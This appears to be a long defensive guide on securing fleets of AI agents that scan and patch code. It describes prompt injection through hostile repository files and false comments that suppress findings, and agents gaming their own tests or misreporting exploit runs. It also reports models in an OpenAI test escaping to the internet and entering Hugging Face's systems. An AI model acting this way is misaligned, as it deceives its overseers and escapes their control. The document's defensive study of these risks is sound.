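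Deleting architecture documents wastes little compute, because the recon agents can write new ones for the next scan and Cloudflare uses almost all its computing budget for hunting. Deletion also removes mistakes that would otherwise mislead later hunters. If hostile text in the repository caused a mistake, though, the new document may repeat it until someone removes the text.

Deleting transcripts can make an intrusion harder to investigate. Mozilla's intruder had access for about a year. Help Net Security reports that, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, F5's intruders had access for at least as long. An operator can keep a smaller log for longer, recording each task, the code version, the names of the files opened and the commands run. Investigators could use this log to find every worker that read a hostile file, then recover the file from the repository's history. The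 harness should remove secrets from the commands before saving them.

### Disclosure and public records

Governments publish some of their code and may have to keep or release records of their work. In early May 2026, NHS England reportedly ordered several hundred repositories closed to the public because AI had made flaws faster to find. On 14 May, the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued guidance that *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) describes as a direct rebuttal.

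That guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, tells departments to keep code open by default. A department that closes a repository should explain the specific risk, set a time limit and review the decision periodically. According to the guidance, publishing code doesn't create weaknesses, and attackers may already have copies of code that a department later makes private. Departments must also agree deadlines for fixing critical and high-severity flaws and show that they meet them. These deadlines limit a fleet's exposure if teams can fix flaws as fast as the fleet finds them.

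The documents a fleet writes about a codebase may need to stay private even when the code is public. The guidance says public repositories should leave out details such as internal network addresses, administrators' entry points and security thresholds when these would make an attack much easier. An agent that also reads configuration files or tickets could put those details into its architecture document.

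The guidance doesn't cover findings or transcripts, or whether the public could request them. A public body should settle this with its lawyers and records staff before the first scan, because a duty to keep records could conflict with deleting findings after repair. It could publish findings as the UK government did for the British hackathons, giving the total number and describing one serious flaw after teams had fixed all the critical ones. Mozilla publishes security bugs once they are no longer dangerous. Even totals can help an attacker if broken down by department, since they suggest where to look first.

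An operator has less control when the flaw is in somebody else's library, because it has to tell the maintainers and other people may report the same flaw. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if sooner. Its earlier policy allowed 90 days. Anthropic usually holds back the full technical details for another 30 days after a patch. An organisation that uses the library may therefore have only a few weeks to update its copies before attackers can read about the flaw.

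## Separating finding, fixing and merging

The controls on tokens, networks and the findings store mostly prevent leaks of information. A fleet that repairs code also needs to protect integrity, meaning that code and data stay correct and change only in approved ways. Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records.

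"A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies" takes two rules from accounting. Staff may change records only through fixed procedures that keep the books consistent, and nobody may carry out every step of a transaction. The second rule is called separation of duties. In the paper's example, different people order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise payment, so an employee who invents a supplier can't pay it without help from the others.

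Repairing a flaw means finding it, writing a fix and merging the fix into the program. If one agent does all three, anyone who steers that agent can change the program.

### How a scanner gains write access

Alberta's project began as a search for flaws, but Anthropic reports that Claude could often write, test and build fixes as well. If a system lacked the tests needed to confirm that a patch was safe, Claude wrote those first. Where code was too old or complex to patch efficiently, Claude rebuilt the system in a newer language, sometimes in four or five days. One rebuilt system was a subsidy portal that had taken five months to build about 25 years ago. Claude now helps the ministry write, review and deploy code, and Alberta plans to add agents that build new software alongside engineers.

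Each of these steps is sensible, since finding a flaw achieves little until someone fixes it. But a job that needed only read access now involves changing programs. Alberta's engineers approved every patch before it shipped, although Anthropic doesn't say how many patches there were or how long each review took. Review also gets harder as the agents do more, because engineers can compare a short patch with the lines it replaces but have to check the whole program when a system is rebuilt. And if the same agent wrote the patch and its tests, the patch may pass only because the agent made the same mistake in both.

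The easiest way to let a scanner fix code is to give its existing identity write permission. The table shows what an attacker could then do by using hostile text to steer that one agent.

| Arrangement | What a steered agent could do |
|---|---|
| One identity reads and writes every repository | Put a backdoor in any program whose main branch is unprotected |
| One identity reads every repository and can create branches in all of them | Propose a harmful change anywhere, and run code in build pipelines before anyone reviews it |
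| The finder only reads, and a separate fixer can create branches in one repository | Mislead the fixer, or do the same damage within that repository |
| The finder and fixer only read, and an ordinary program opens the pull request | Propose a harmful change to one repository, within limits that the program enforces |

Permission to create a branch can be enough to leak access tokens, even if nobody merges the branch. Many pipelines automatically test each new branch, and some have access tokens available while they do so. A steered agent could add a test that sends those tokens to an attacker.

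Neither the finder nor the fixer should have a write token. The fixer can work on a snapshot of one repository and return a diff. A small program with its own identity, the publisher, then creates the branch and opens the pull request. The publisher should refuse changes to pipeline settings, dependency lists and agents' instruction files unless a person has allowed them for that fix. Since any source file can contain code that runs during a test, the pipeline should also test these branches without credentials.

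Separate identities don't stop hostile text from passing between agents. Cloudflare's hunters attach a proposed patch to every finding, and its fixer starts from that patch. Someone who steers a hunter can therefore influence a change to the code even though the hunter can't write to the repository. The checks between finding and merging have to catch such changes.

### The gates between a finding and a merge

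Cloudflare's validator can't file findings of its own, because an agent that judges its own work will confidently approve everything. The validator can still reject a real flaw, so the harness should keep rejected findings and a person should check a sample of them. Cloudflare also has a category for plausible findings that need manual reproduction, so uncertain cases don't have to be rejected.

Comments in a repository cannot affect how plain code checks the cited files, the patch and the test. But this code catches only invented locations and malformed files, so it will accept a false claim about a real file.

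The proof of concept then has to work on the original source, but even a successful run may not demonstrate a vulnerability. Cloudflare saw agents report a critical vulnerability after writing a test that showed only that a command-execution function runs commands. The validator therefore has to judge whether the exploit crosses a real security boundary.

Who runs the exploit also matters. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a prototype that wrote patches for 23 findings. Each exploit had to work before the patch, fail after it and work again once the patch was removed. All 23 passed, but the results came from the agent's own transcript of the output, so an agent that misreported a run could have passed too. Using ordinary software to run the exploit avoids this. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) does this and records the exploit as reproduced, blocked or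 inconclusive. A timeout or failed build counts as inconclusive, since a broken test machine could otherwise make a useless patch look successful.

The next gate requires a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. In Cloudflare's system, the fixer rewrites both the patch and its tests to match the repository's style, so it can change the test used to check its own work. The harness could prevent this by keeping the test that the validator approved and running that copy. Cloudflare's fixer also normally runs only the affected test, so it may not detect that a patch has broken another feature.

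#### What a passing test leaves open

A test based on one exploit shows only that the patch blocks that exploit. Iranmanesh and colleagues had an agent attack patched programs again, using 101 known vulnerabilities in real projects. In 41% of runs, it found a different working exploit for the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original one.

People make incomplete fixes too. One of the projects was plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A hostile archive could write files outside the destination folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. For the folder `/tmp/x/target`, the check blocked most outside paths but allowed `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

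P2Patch gives each new exploit to the patching agent as another requirement. Its final patches stopped 84.7% of attacks that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code. The official fixes block all of these attacks. The extra round of attack is worth having for important flaws, but about 15% of the unseen attacks still worked.

A patch can also stop an exploit by removing something users need. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) give an example from PHP in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of values and can accept a number together with a number written as text. A flaw in how it recognised text could crash the program. The developers' patch corrected the faulty check, while a more defensive alternative rejected all mixed inputs. Both patches stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, and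 only a new test from the developers exposed the difference.

Patches that stop an exploit seem to break intended functions often. *CodeMechanic* (2026) manually audited the 51 patches from its own system that had stopped the exploit and found that 17 had this problem. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable for judging whether a patch repairs the underlying defect, but too slow for large backlogs.

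#### The merge

Cloudflare's fixer never merges code, and a person must review its branch. The code-hosting platform should enforce this, because a model may ignore an instruction not to merge. The publisher's identity shouldn't be able to approve a change or alter branch protection rules. Any edit to the branch should cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise, a steered agent could replace a harmless patch after someone had approved it.

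A rule that requires two identities doesn't guarantee two independent parties. An engineer could direct an agent to write a patch and then approve the patch personally, and the platform would record the agent as the author and the engineer as the reviewer. Nash and Poland, who examined Clark and Wilson's rules in light of commercial practice, discuss dynamic separation of duty, where what someone may do depends on what they have already done. Under such a rule, any engineer could direct agents or approve patches, but not do both for the same patch. This suits a small team that can't spare a full-time reviewer.

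### Whether a second model gives an independent review

Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and another, which it describes as an "unbiased, adversarial third party", to triage them. If that description is right, an attacker has to fool two very different reviewers. Cloudflare finds that different models turn up different bugs in the same program. But it also says a single run of its early audit tool found only about half the bugs that several runs did. Two runs of one model would therefore differ too, and Cloudflare doesn't separate the effect of switching models from the effect of running again.

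Suppose 10% of hostile files fool the first model and 10% fool the second. If the failures are independent, 1% fool both. But if 60% of the files that fool the first model also fool the second, 6% fool both, and an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

There is some evidence that different models fail in the same ways. In the GitInject tests, hostile instruction files worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily have helped. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Reviewing papers is different from reviewing code, and the AI reviewers may have agreed about real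 faults, but the result suggests that a person adds a more distinct view than another model does.

The two models also read the same repository, including any hostile text in it. An operator could remove comments and instruction files from the second model's copy, and withhold the first model's argument so that the second reaches its own conclusion. But the second model would then lose some honest explanations and probably make more mistakes. Running the exploit with ordinary code is a more independent check, because no wording in the repository can change what the exploit does.

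Neither check helps if the first model reports nothing. In Cloudflare's design, the second model judges only findings that a harness has already produced, so it never receives a flaw that hostile text has caused every hunter to ignore. Cloudflare reruns any hunter that finishes without a finding, mainly because an empty result can indicate a crash. But if the same model reads the same text again, it may well make the same mistake. To catch a suppressed flaw, the second model would have to search the code itself. Searching is the expensive stage, so an operator might add this second search only for its most sensitive repositories.

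### Human approval at volume

The strongest objection to relying on people to merge patches is that they stop checking properly when there is too much to check. Cloudflare's fixer takes about five minutes per bug, so it can prepare 80 patches in under seven hours. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each patch would need 40 hours.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of pull requests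 without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

The company didn't reverse more of its changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it comes from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI. It is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because people wouldn't reverse or fix a backdoor they hadn't noticed.

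The problem seems to be the volume of changes more than reviewers taking less care with AI-written code. Within the company, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get human review as others by the same author in the same month. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have checked a change without leaving a record. But in repositories with both human and agent authors, the paper's counts show that a person took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. AI-written code may even need more attention per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written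 code, though He and colleagues found no such difference.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't match the pace of agents, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action, such as reading sensitive files, without a close look. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they suggest that an engineer who reads every patch carefully may still approve a wishlist request for a production file without checking it closely.

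#### Spending review time where it matters

One remedy is to give riskier patches more time. If a reviewer spent an hour on each of the 10 most urgent of Cloudflare's 80 patches and ten minutes on each of the others, the total review time would fall from 40 hours to about 22.

A flaw's severity is a poor guide to how dangerous its patch is. A fix for a minor bug may change the login system, and an attacker who can influence patches would target whichever category gets the least scrutiny. Ordinary code should therefore set the level of review based on the files and functions a patch changes, without relying on a model's opinion. A paper by He and colleagues recommends deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read. For a fleet that reads hostile text, there is good reason to exempt no patch from human review, even if some get only a brief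 look.

Keeping patches small saves time without lowering the standard. The 23 patches in *The History Is the Detector* had a median of eight changed lines, and 21 touched a single file. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-written pull request had 66 changed lines. A publisher could return any security fix of more than, say, 30 lines for a simpler version or send it to a slower review. This limit wouldn't work for replacements like Alberta's subsidy portal, which need the same testing as any new system, including a comparison with the old program on the same inputs.

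An operator can also limit how many patches the fixer submits for review. If a reviewer has ten hours a week and needs half an hour per patch, the fixer should submit no more than about 20 a week. The limit reduces security less than it seems to, because a patch protects nobody while it waits for review. It also prevents a backlog that tempts reviewers to approve patches without reading them. Patches for urgent flaws should be reviewed first, and if these alone reach the limit every week, the organisation needs more reviewers.

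Tiering and queue limits help only if reviewers use the time they get to review carefully. The operator can test whether they do by occasionally submitting patches with known faults, telling a senior engineer beforehand so that the patches can't be released, and counting how often reviewers catch the faults.

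## Detecting misuse and stopping the fleet

Security teams often catch a stolen account by its unusual volume, as when an employee who normally opens ten repositories suddenly copies a thousand. This works badly for a fleet, whose job is to read every repository quickly. Alberta's agents went through 170 repositories an hour. If an alarm went off only at twice that rate, a thief could take almost another 170 an hour without triggering it and copy the whole estate in about 20 hours. A lower threshold would cause false alarms whenever the operator added workers.

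### Matching every read to a task

The scheduler records which repositories it assigned and when, so the operator can check that each read by the fleet's identity matches a task the scheduler issued. Any other read should trigger an alert. This exact test wouldn't work for human developers, because nobody can list in advance the files a developer will need next week.

On GitHub, a hash of the access token can link an agent's task to entries in the audit log. When the credential broker issues a token, it saves the hash with the task number, repository and expiry time. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, entries for actions outside the website include a hash of the token used, even if the token was issued to a GitHub App. A small program can then match the broker's hashes with those in GitHub's log.

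| Result of the comparison | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A hash that the broker never issued | Someone has the App's key or can sign with it |
| A known hash with the wrong repository | The broker issued a token that was too broad |
| A second download with the same token | Someone copied the token, or the fetcher retried after an error |
| A read after the task ended | The broker failed to cancel the token |
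| A task with no read | The download failed, so nobody scanned the repository |

Retries would probably cause most of the false alarms. The fetcher can avoid them by requesting a new token for each attempt.

The comparison also depends on a complete log. When GitHub added hashes to Git events such as clones, its *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) listed several kinds of token and key but not App tokens. An operator should therefore make a test clone with an App token and check that the hash appears. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise*, the log includes API requests only if an administrator enables them, and only in the streamed version. Without that setting, a thief who fetched files through the API instead of cloning might leave no entry to match.

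An attacker who controls the scheduler can issue tasks that make every read look legitimate, so the monitoring program should also compare tasks with a human-approved scan plan that the scheduler can't edit. For tasks that agents create, the program can apply the broker's rules again.

A steered worker that reads only its assigned repository also passes the test. Detecting this misuse requires a record of what the worker did after reading.

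### What to record, and where

Each record should let an investigator trace a suspicious event to the text that caused it and to the person who approved the scan. In the table, a commit is one saved version of a repository.

| Field | Component that writes it | What an investigator can find |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, task and parent task | Scheduler | The chain of tasks that led to this one |
| Repository and commit | Fetcher | The exact text the worker received |
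| Token hash | Broker | The matching entry in the code host's log |
| Tool call | Program that passes commands into the sandbox | The point where the worker left its task |
| Destination | Firewall, model gateway and package mirror | Attempts to send data out |
| Model version | Model gateway | Other tasks that ran on the same model |
| Responsible person | Scheduler | Who approved the scan |

The model version may not fully identify what ran. Cloudflare warns that providers can change settings such as caching and the model's effort level without changing the version, so the record also needs to include the date and any details the provider returns.

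The parent task matters because agents create tasks for other agents. In one hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, several agents handle a payment and nobody can tell which of them caused an error. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to define in policy who owns the risk. In a fleet, every chain of tasks should lead back to a named person, rather than a team, who can explain why they approved a particular scan.

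These records take little space, so the operator can keep them after deleting the transcripts. If 200 workers each make a tool call every ten seconds, they produce about 1.7 million records a day, or less than 1 GB at 500 bytes each.

No agent should be able to change the log. The joint guidance gives the example of an insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. Programs outside the sandbox should write the records and send them to a service that accepts new entries but can't edit old ones.

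GitHub's system for running agents in pipelines takes a similar approach. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) describes a firewall that records network activity, a proxy that records requests to the model, and a gateway that records tool calls, all outside the agent's container. GitHub also records some events inside the container, such as access to environment variables. Those records are useful leads, but hostile code that took over the container might be able to falsify them.

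Even a component outside the sandbox can fail. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and asked models to complete a benchmark of hacking skill. The models got onto the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the benchmark's solution.

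A fleet's package mirror and model gateway are also internally hosted software, and its hunters try to write exploits. A worker that took over the gateway could stop it from recording the worker's connections. The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check each other. In a fleet, the simplest version is a second network log on a machine that the gateway can't reach.

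The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to continuously monitor agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, and to keep comprehensive logs. People should be able to review an agent's actions, reverse them where necessary, and interrupt or halt the agent. Under the joint guidance, operators should also monitor agents' internal reasoning and flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. This is harder to do reliably than matching reads to tasks, because a program has to interpret free text that hostile code may have influenced. Neither document specifies which fields a log record should contain or the order in which to shut a system down.

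### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential or file planted so that any use of it alerts the defender. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a common kind, an Amazon cloud key that has no permissions and isn't connected to any of the defender's systems, so an intruder who tries it gains no access.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how this worked in an attack on the company, which makes monitoring software. On 26 April 2025, an intruder used a vulnerable GitHub workflow to steal secrets, then ran TruffleHog to see which ones worked. One of them was a honeytoken, and the alarm went off when TruffleHog queried Amazon for the key's owner. Grafana Labs says it contained the intrusion within minutes. The company had planted some honeytokens for the whole organisation and others for single repositories, so the alert also showed where the intruder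 had got in. The intruder later deleted a copied repository, pull requests and workflow runs to hide the attack.

A fleet can locate a leak even more precisely. The fetcher already removes known secrets from each snapshot, so it would also remove a honeytoken stored in the repository. It could then insert one unique to that task's snapshot. If someone uses the repository's honeytoken, the code probably leaked from the code host or a developer's computer. If someone uses the snapshot's, the code leaked from the fleet, and the operator knows from which task. A full scan of Alberta's estate would need at least 3,400 honeytokens. Grafana Labs has deployed tens of thousands, although it warns that services limit how quickly customers can create them.

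A worker in a properly closed sandbox can't contact Amazon, so an alert from the honeytoken key in a snapshot means the key got out or the sandbox failed. The alert doesn't identify who used the key. It may have been one of the organisation's own secret scanners, which test the keys they find. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* says the company adds a note to alerts that look like TruffleHog's routine checks. An operator should compare these alerts with its own scanning schedule, but shouldn't dismiss them all, because the intruder at Grafana Labs also used TruffleHog.

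Honeytokens don't detect thieves who never try the decoy keys, such as an intelligence service that only wants the code. A careful thief may also recognise the decoys. Grafana Labs says the secret scanner TruffleHog identifies the free version of these tokens without contacting Amazon, and the company paid for a version that TruffleHog couldn't recognise.

An operator could catch some people who steal findings by planting a fake one in the findings store. The entry would convincingly claim that a certain address on a public server has a serious flaw. Nobody has an honest reason to visit that address, so a request to it suggests that someone outside has read the store. The few people who triage findings would have to know about the fake entry, so an insider among them could avoid it.

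### Testing the fleet with planted flaws

None of this detects hostile text that makes the fleet overlook a flaw, because the worker's reads and connections look normal. The operator can instead test how often the fleet misses flaws it should find.

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a codebase, so Cloudflare doesn't claim to know what share of real flaws its harness misses. It tracks whether repeated runs find new bugs and whether coverage grows, and it tests each prompt change on a repository reserved for testing. Planted flaws provide a more direct measure because the operator knows where they are.

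The fetcher can add these flaws to snapshots, so they never enter the real program. Suppose it plants 40 and the fleet finds 30. The measured detection rate is 75%, but with so few flaws the true rate could be from about 60% to 86%. The operator needs many planted flaws, or results from several months, to notice a small decline.

Invented flaws may be easier to find than real ones. A more realistic test reintroduces old bugs from the organisation's private code by undoing their fixes. The models shouldn't receive notes on those bugs, including hints like those Okta gave its agents. The planted flaws also shouldn't look like a test, since the joint guidance warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The harness should remove the resulting findings before developers see them and keep the list of planted flaws where no agent can read it.

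To measure suppression, the operator can plant the same flaw in pairs of snapshots and add a false note to one of each pair, such as a comment that another team has already reviewed the function. If the fleet finds the flaw in 75% of the plain snapshots but only 40% of those with the note, such notes can hide many of the flaws it would otherwise find. GitInject made this comparison by removing the instruction file, and Claude then flagged the flaw.

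#### Runs that only look clean

A scan may also find nothing because it never ran properly. Cloudflare found that a temporary error from the model provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a response marked as successful. The harness then treats the task as complete and records an empty result. Cloudflare advises checking the response text for such errors as well as the status.

The company also looks for hunts that finish suspiciously fast and create no further tasks. Its harness reruns every hunt without findings, which catches temporary failures, but a permanently broken build could fail the same way every time. Planting one easy flaw in each hunter's assigned area would help detect this, because a hunter that misses it probably didn't do its job. After two or three failures, the operator could send the repository to a person instead of rerunning the hunt.

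#### Planted instructions

The operator should test the fleet's susceptibility to injection separately. The operator can hide harmless instructions in snapshots, such as a comment telling AI agents to include a certain word in their reports or to look up a certain internal name. The harness then counts how many workers follow them. The test should cover comments, documentation, file names and instruction files separately, since models respond to them differently.

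If none of 300 workers obeys a test instruction, the true rate of obedience to that instruction is probably below about 1%. The rate could be much higher for a different instruction, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they adapted their attacks to each defence. Testers should therefore keep writing new instructions, and the operator should repeat the test whenever the model changes. The joint guidance also recommends regular exercises of this kind aimed specifically at agents.

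A worker that obeys a planted instruction shows which permissions and network routes the operator is relying on, even though it hasn't caused an incident. If workers obey planted instructions much more often after a model update, the operator should return to the previous model until someone understands why.

### Stopping the fleet

An alert justifies an immediate stop when it reports a read with an unknown token, a connection to a forbidden address, or the use of a snapshot's honeytoken. The joint guidance recommends monitoring that can pause agents automatically. Stopping the fleet for a false alarm does little harm, because a harness like Cloudflare's saves its results continuously and loses only the tasks in progress. The person on duty should therefore be able to stop the fleet without asking a manager.

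The steps should come in this order:

1. **Halt the scheduler.** No new workers start, and nothing requests new tokens while the operator is cancelling old ones.
2. **Revoke the tokens at the broker.** The broker cancels every token still in use, and an administrator withdraws its permission to sign with the App's key. If someone may have copied the key itself, the administrator must also delete it at GitHub, because the thief doesn't need the broker.
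3. **Cut egress.** The firewall closes the remaining routes to the model gateway, the package mirror and the findings store. Workers that are still running can no longer send anything out or ask the model what to do next.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator freezes the workers' machines and copies their disks and memory, along with the logs, the transcripts and the findings store.
5. **Rotate the secrets.** The responsible teams cancel and replace every secret in the repositories that were exposed.

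A single script can complete the first three steps in seconds, so their order matters mainly when one of them fails. If the alert shows that data is leaving, it makes sense to close the network first.

Speed matters most when tokens grant broad access. At one repository a second, a thief whose token covers every repository can copy 600 of them during a ten-minute delay. Under the joint guidance, organisations should test their response procedures. A fleet's operator can do this by running the script during a normal scan and timing how long the last worker takes to stop.

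#### Keeping the evidence

The harness normally destroys each workspace when its task ends, so the stop script has to turn off this cleanup first. It should also suspend the scheduled deletion of transcripts and findings. Investigators should open copies of the frozen machines only in a sandbox, as with transcripts.

The code host may delete log entries sooner than investigators expect. GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* says that most events are kept for up to six months but Git events for only seven days. The European Commission's security team received its first alerts five days after the attacker began using the stolen cloud key. With the same delay, a fleet's investigators would have two days to save the record of the first stolen repositories.

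Continuously streaming the audit log to the organisation's own storage avoids this deadline. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* says the stream includes Git events and a customer can pause it for up to seven days without losing data. A thief with administrator rights might try to turn the stream off, so an interruption should raise an alert.

### Replacing exposed secrets

The log determines which repositories count as exposed. A steered worker exposes the repository it was assigned, and a stolen token exposes every repository it covers. A stolen App key exposes every repository where the App is installed, unless the code host's log is complete enough to prove that the thief read fewer. Removing secrets from snapshots helps only against a steered worker, because a thief with a token or key can download the original files.

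The next table estimates the time needed to check and replace hardcoded secrets. It uses GitGuardian's figure that 32.2% of internal repositories contain a hardcoded secret, and the earlier assumption that 2% contain a working one. It also assumes one secret in each of these repositories, half an hour to check whether it works, and four hours to replace it if it does.

| Exposed | Repositories | With a secret to check | With a working secret | Staff time |
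|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's repository | 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 minutes on average |
| One ministry's pool in Alberta | 126 | 41 | 2.5 | 30 hours |
| Alberta's whole estate | 3,400 | 1,095 | 68 | 820 hours |

A team of five would need about four weeks to cover the whole estate, and each working key would stay usable until someone got to it. The actual work probably grows faster than the number of repositories, because a working key may open a system that holds more keys, which then need replacing too.

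The order in which credentials are revoked and replaced also matters. The Trivy team took several days to replace its credentials. The security company Mondoo's description of the attack, *CVE-2026-33634*, points out that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets as they appeared. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* concludes that an organisation should revoke all its credentials at once before issuing any replacements.

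Revoking every credential at once could force a government to switch off payments or health services while teams install new keys. A reasonable compromise is to immediately revoke every credential that can read other secrets or change code, such as pipeline tokens, administrator keys and the master keys of secret stores. An attacker who has lost those can't easily collect the replacements, so teams can replace the rest service by service. This requires a list of what each credential opens, which the organisation has to make before an incident.

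Many organisations never finish this step. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* reports that Truffle Security checked 64,024 leaked Amazon keys and found that 88% still worked. Only 14% had ever been replaced. Amazon had flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, some more than three years earlier, and all of them still worked. Truffle Security sells a product for this problem, but the result suggests that a warning alone doesn't get a key cancelled. A team should mark a secret as replaced only after a login with the old one has failed.

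Before restarting the fleet, the operator also has to deal with the work that compromised agents produced. The task records show which findings and patches came from those agents, including patches already merged. Engineers should review those patches again and revert any they can't explain. The affected repositories need a new scan after someone has removed the hostile text or configured the harness to exclude it.

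## How much one fleet should cover and where the model runs

Alberta gave its agents every repository it owns, while the UK started with code that was already public. They chose differently because they disagree about whether it is riskier to move quickly or slowly.

In the Info-Tech Research Group interview *The Government AI Playbook That's Saving $2M a Week*, Janak Alford, Alberta's deputy minister of technology and innovation, says the least dangerous response to AI is to engage with it "carefully but quickly", and that staying out would be the radical choice. He was talking about AI in government generally, but the argument also applies to old code. According to Anthropic, Alberta's team estimates that a traditional review of the same code would have taken about 6.5 years. On that schedule, the average repository would have waited more than three years.

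Attackers don't need the strongest models to search for flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of the weaker models Anthropic tested, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that its Fable 5 model had identified for Amazon researchers. Every model tested could also reproduce the one exploit in the researchers' report. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down that report, which had led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

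The case for starting small is that a fleet gives attackers a new target and teams can repair only so many flaws at once. That case is strongest for private code, which attackers would first have to steal. But a government that starts with its least sensitive code leaves until last its tax and social services systems, which may be the ones attackers want most.

### Whether a full scan can follow the joint guidance

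The joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published on 1 May 2026 warns against giving agents "broad or unrestricted access" and limits them to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

A fleet could arguably meet the condition on access if a credential broker limits each worker to one repository, because no single agent would have broad access, although the fleet would. The condition on tasks is harder to meet, because searching a tax system for ways to break in is sensitive work however little of the code each worker can read. Taken literally, the advice rules out using agents to scan most of a government's private code, even one department at a time.

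Other parts of the document are less strict. For high-stakes actions, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend requiring agreement from several agents and approval from a person, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. They also recommend expanding access in phases, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". On this reading, a fleet could eventually cover every repository, but Alberta's approach of scanning them all at once would still not comply.

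The British approach comes closer, although its findings were sensitive even if the code wasn't. Muncaster describes GC3, which ran the hackathons, as an initiative of a government department and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre also co-wrote the joint guidance, so the hackathons and the guidance may reflect the same thinking.

The agencies group the risks of agents into five categories. The last column below applies each one to a fleet.

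| Category | Example of the risk | Effect of covering more code |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A stolen or misused credential may open more repositories |
| Design and configuration | Weak separation lets an intruder move between agents | One department's problem can spread to others |
| Behaviour | An agent hides vulnerabilities instead of reporting them | The same model may miss the same flaws everywhere |
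| Structural | Other agents accept one agent's false output | A mistake in a shared document reaches more workers |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent caused an error | More departments depend on decisions they didn't make |

Narrow tokens and separate machines address most of the first two risks. They help much less when a model overlooks a flaw, so an operator also needs to know how well the fleet detects flaws before expanding it.

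### One fleet or several

The table compares four arrangements, using Alberta's estate as the example where possible.

| Arrangement | Blast radius | Cross-repository coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central fleet | Up to all 3,400 repositories | All connections, if the design allows tracing | One team and one harness |
| A fleet for each department | 126 repositories on average | Connections within a department | Up to 27 teams and harnesses |
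| Public code first | The findings, since the code is already public | Connections between public repositories | Low, because there is less code to review and protect |
| Rules engine first | Flagged excerpts if someone steers a model, or everything if someone steals the engine's token | Only connections that the rules can detect | Fewer model tokens, but staff must maintain the rules |

Separate fleets limit the worst case, but they don't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose each fleet has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that exposes every repository it covers. A single fleet covering all 3,400 repositories would expose an average of 0.01 × 3,400 = 34 a year. With 27 fleets of 126 repositories each, the average is 27 × 0.01 × 126, which is also about 34. If the fleets fail independently, the chance of at least one compromise in a year rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%,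 but each compromise exposes 126 repositories instead of 3,400.

Small departments may also protect their fleets less well. If the risk per fleet were 3%, the average loss would rise to 102 repositories a year. Separate fleets are still worthwhile if losing all 3,400 repositories at once is much more than 27 times as bad as losing 126. It could be that much worse, because a thief who has all the repositories can combine details from different departments and use one department's keys to enter another's systems.

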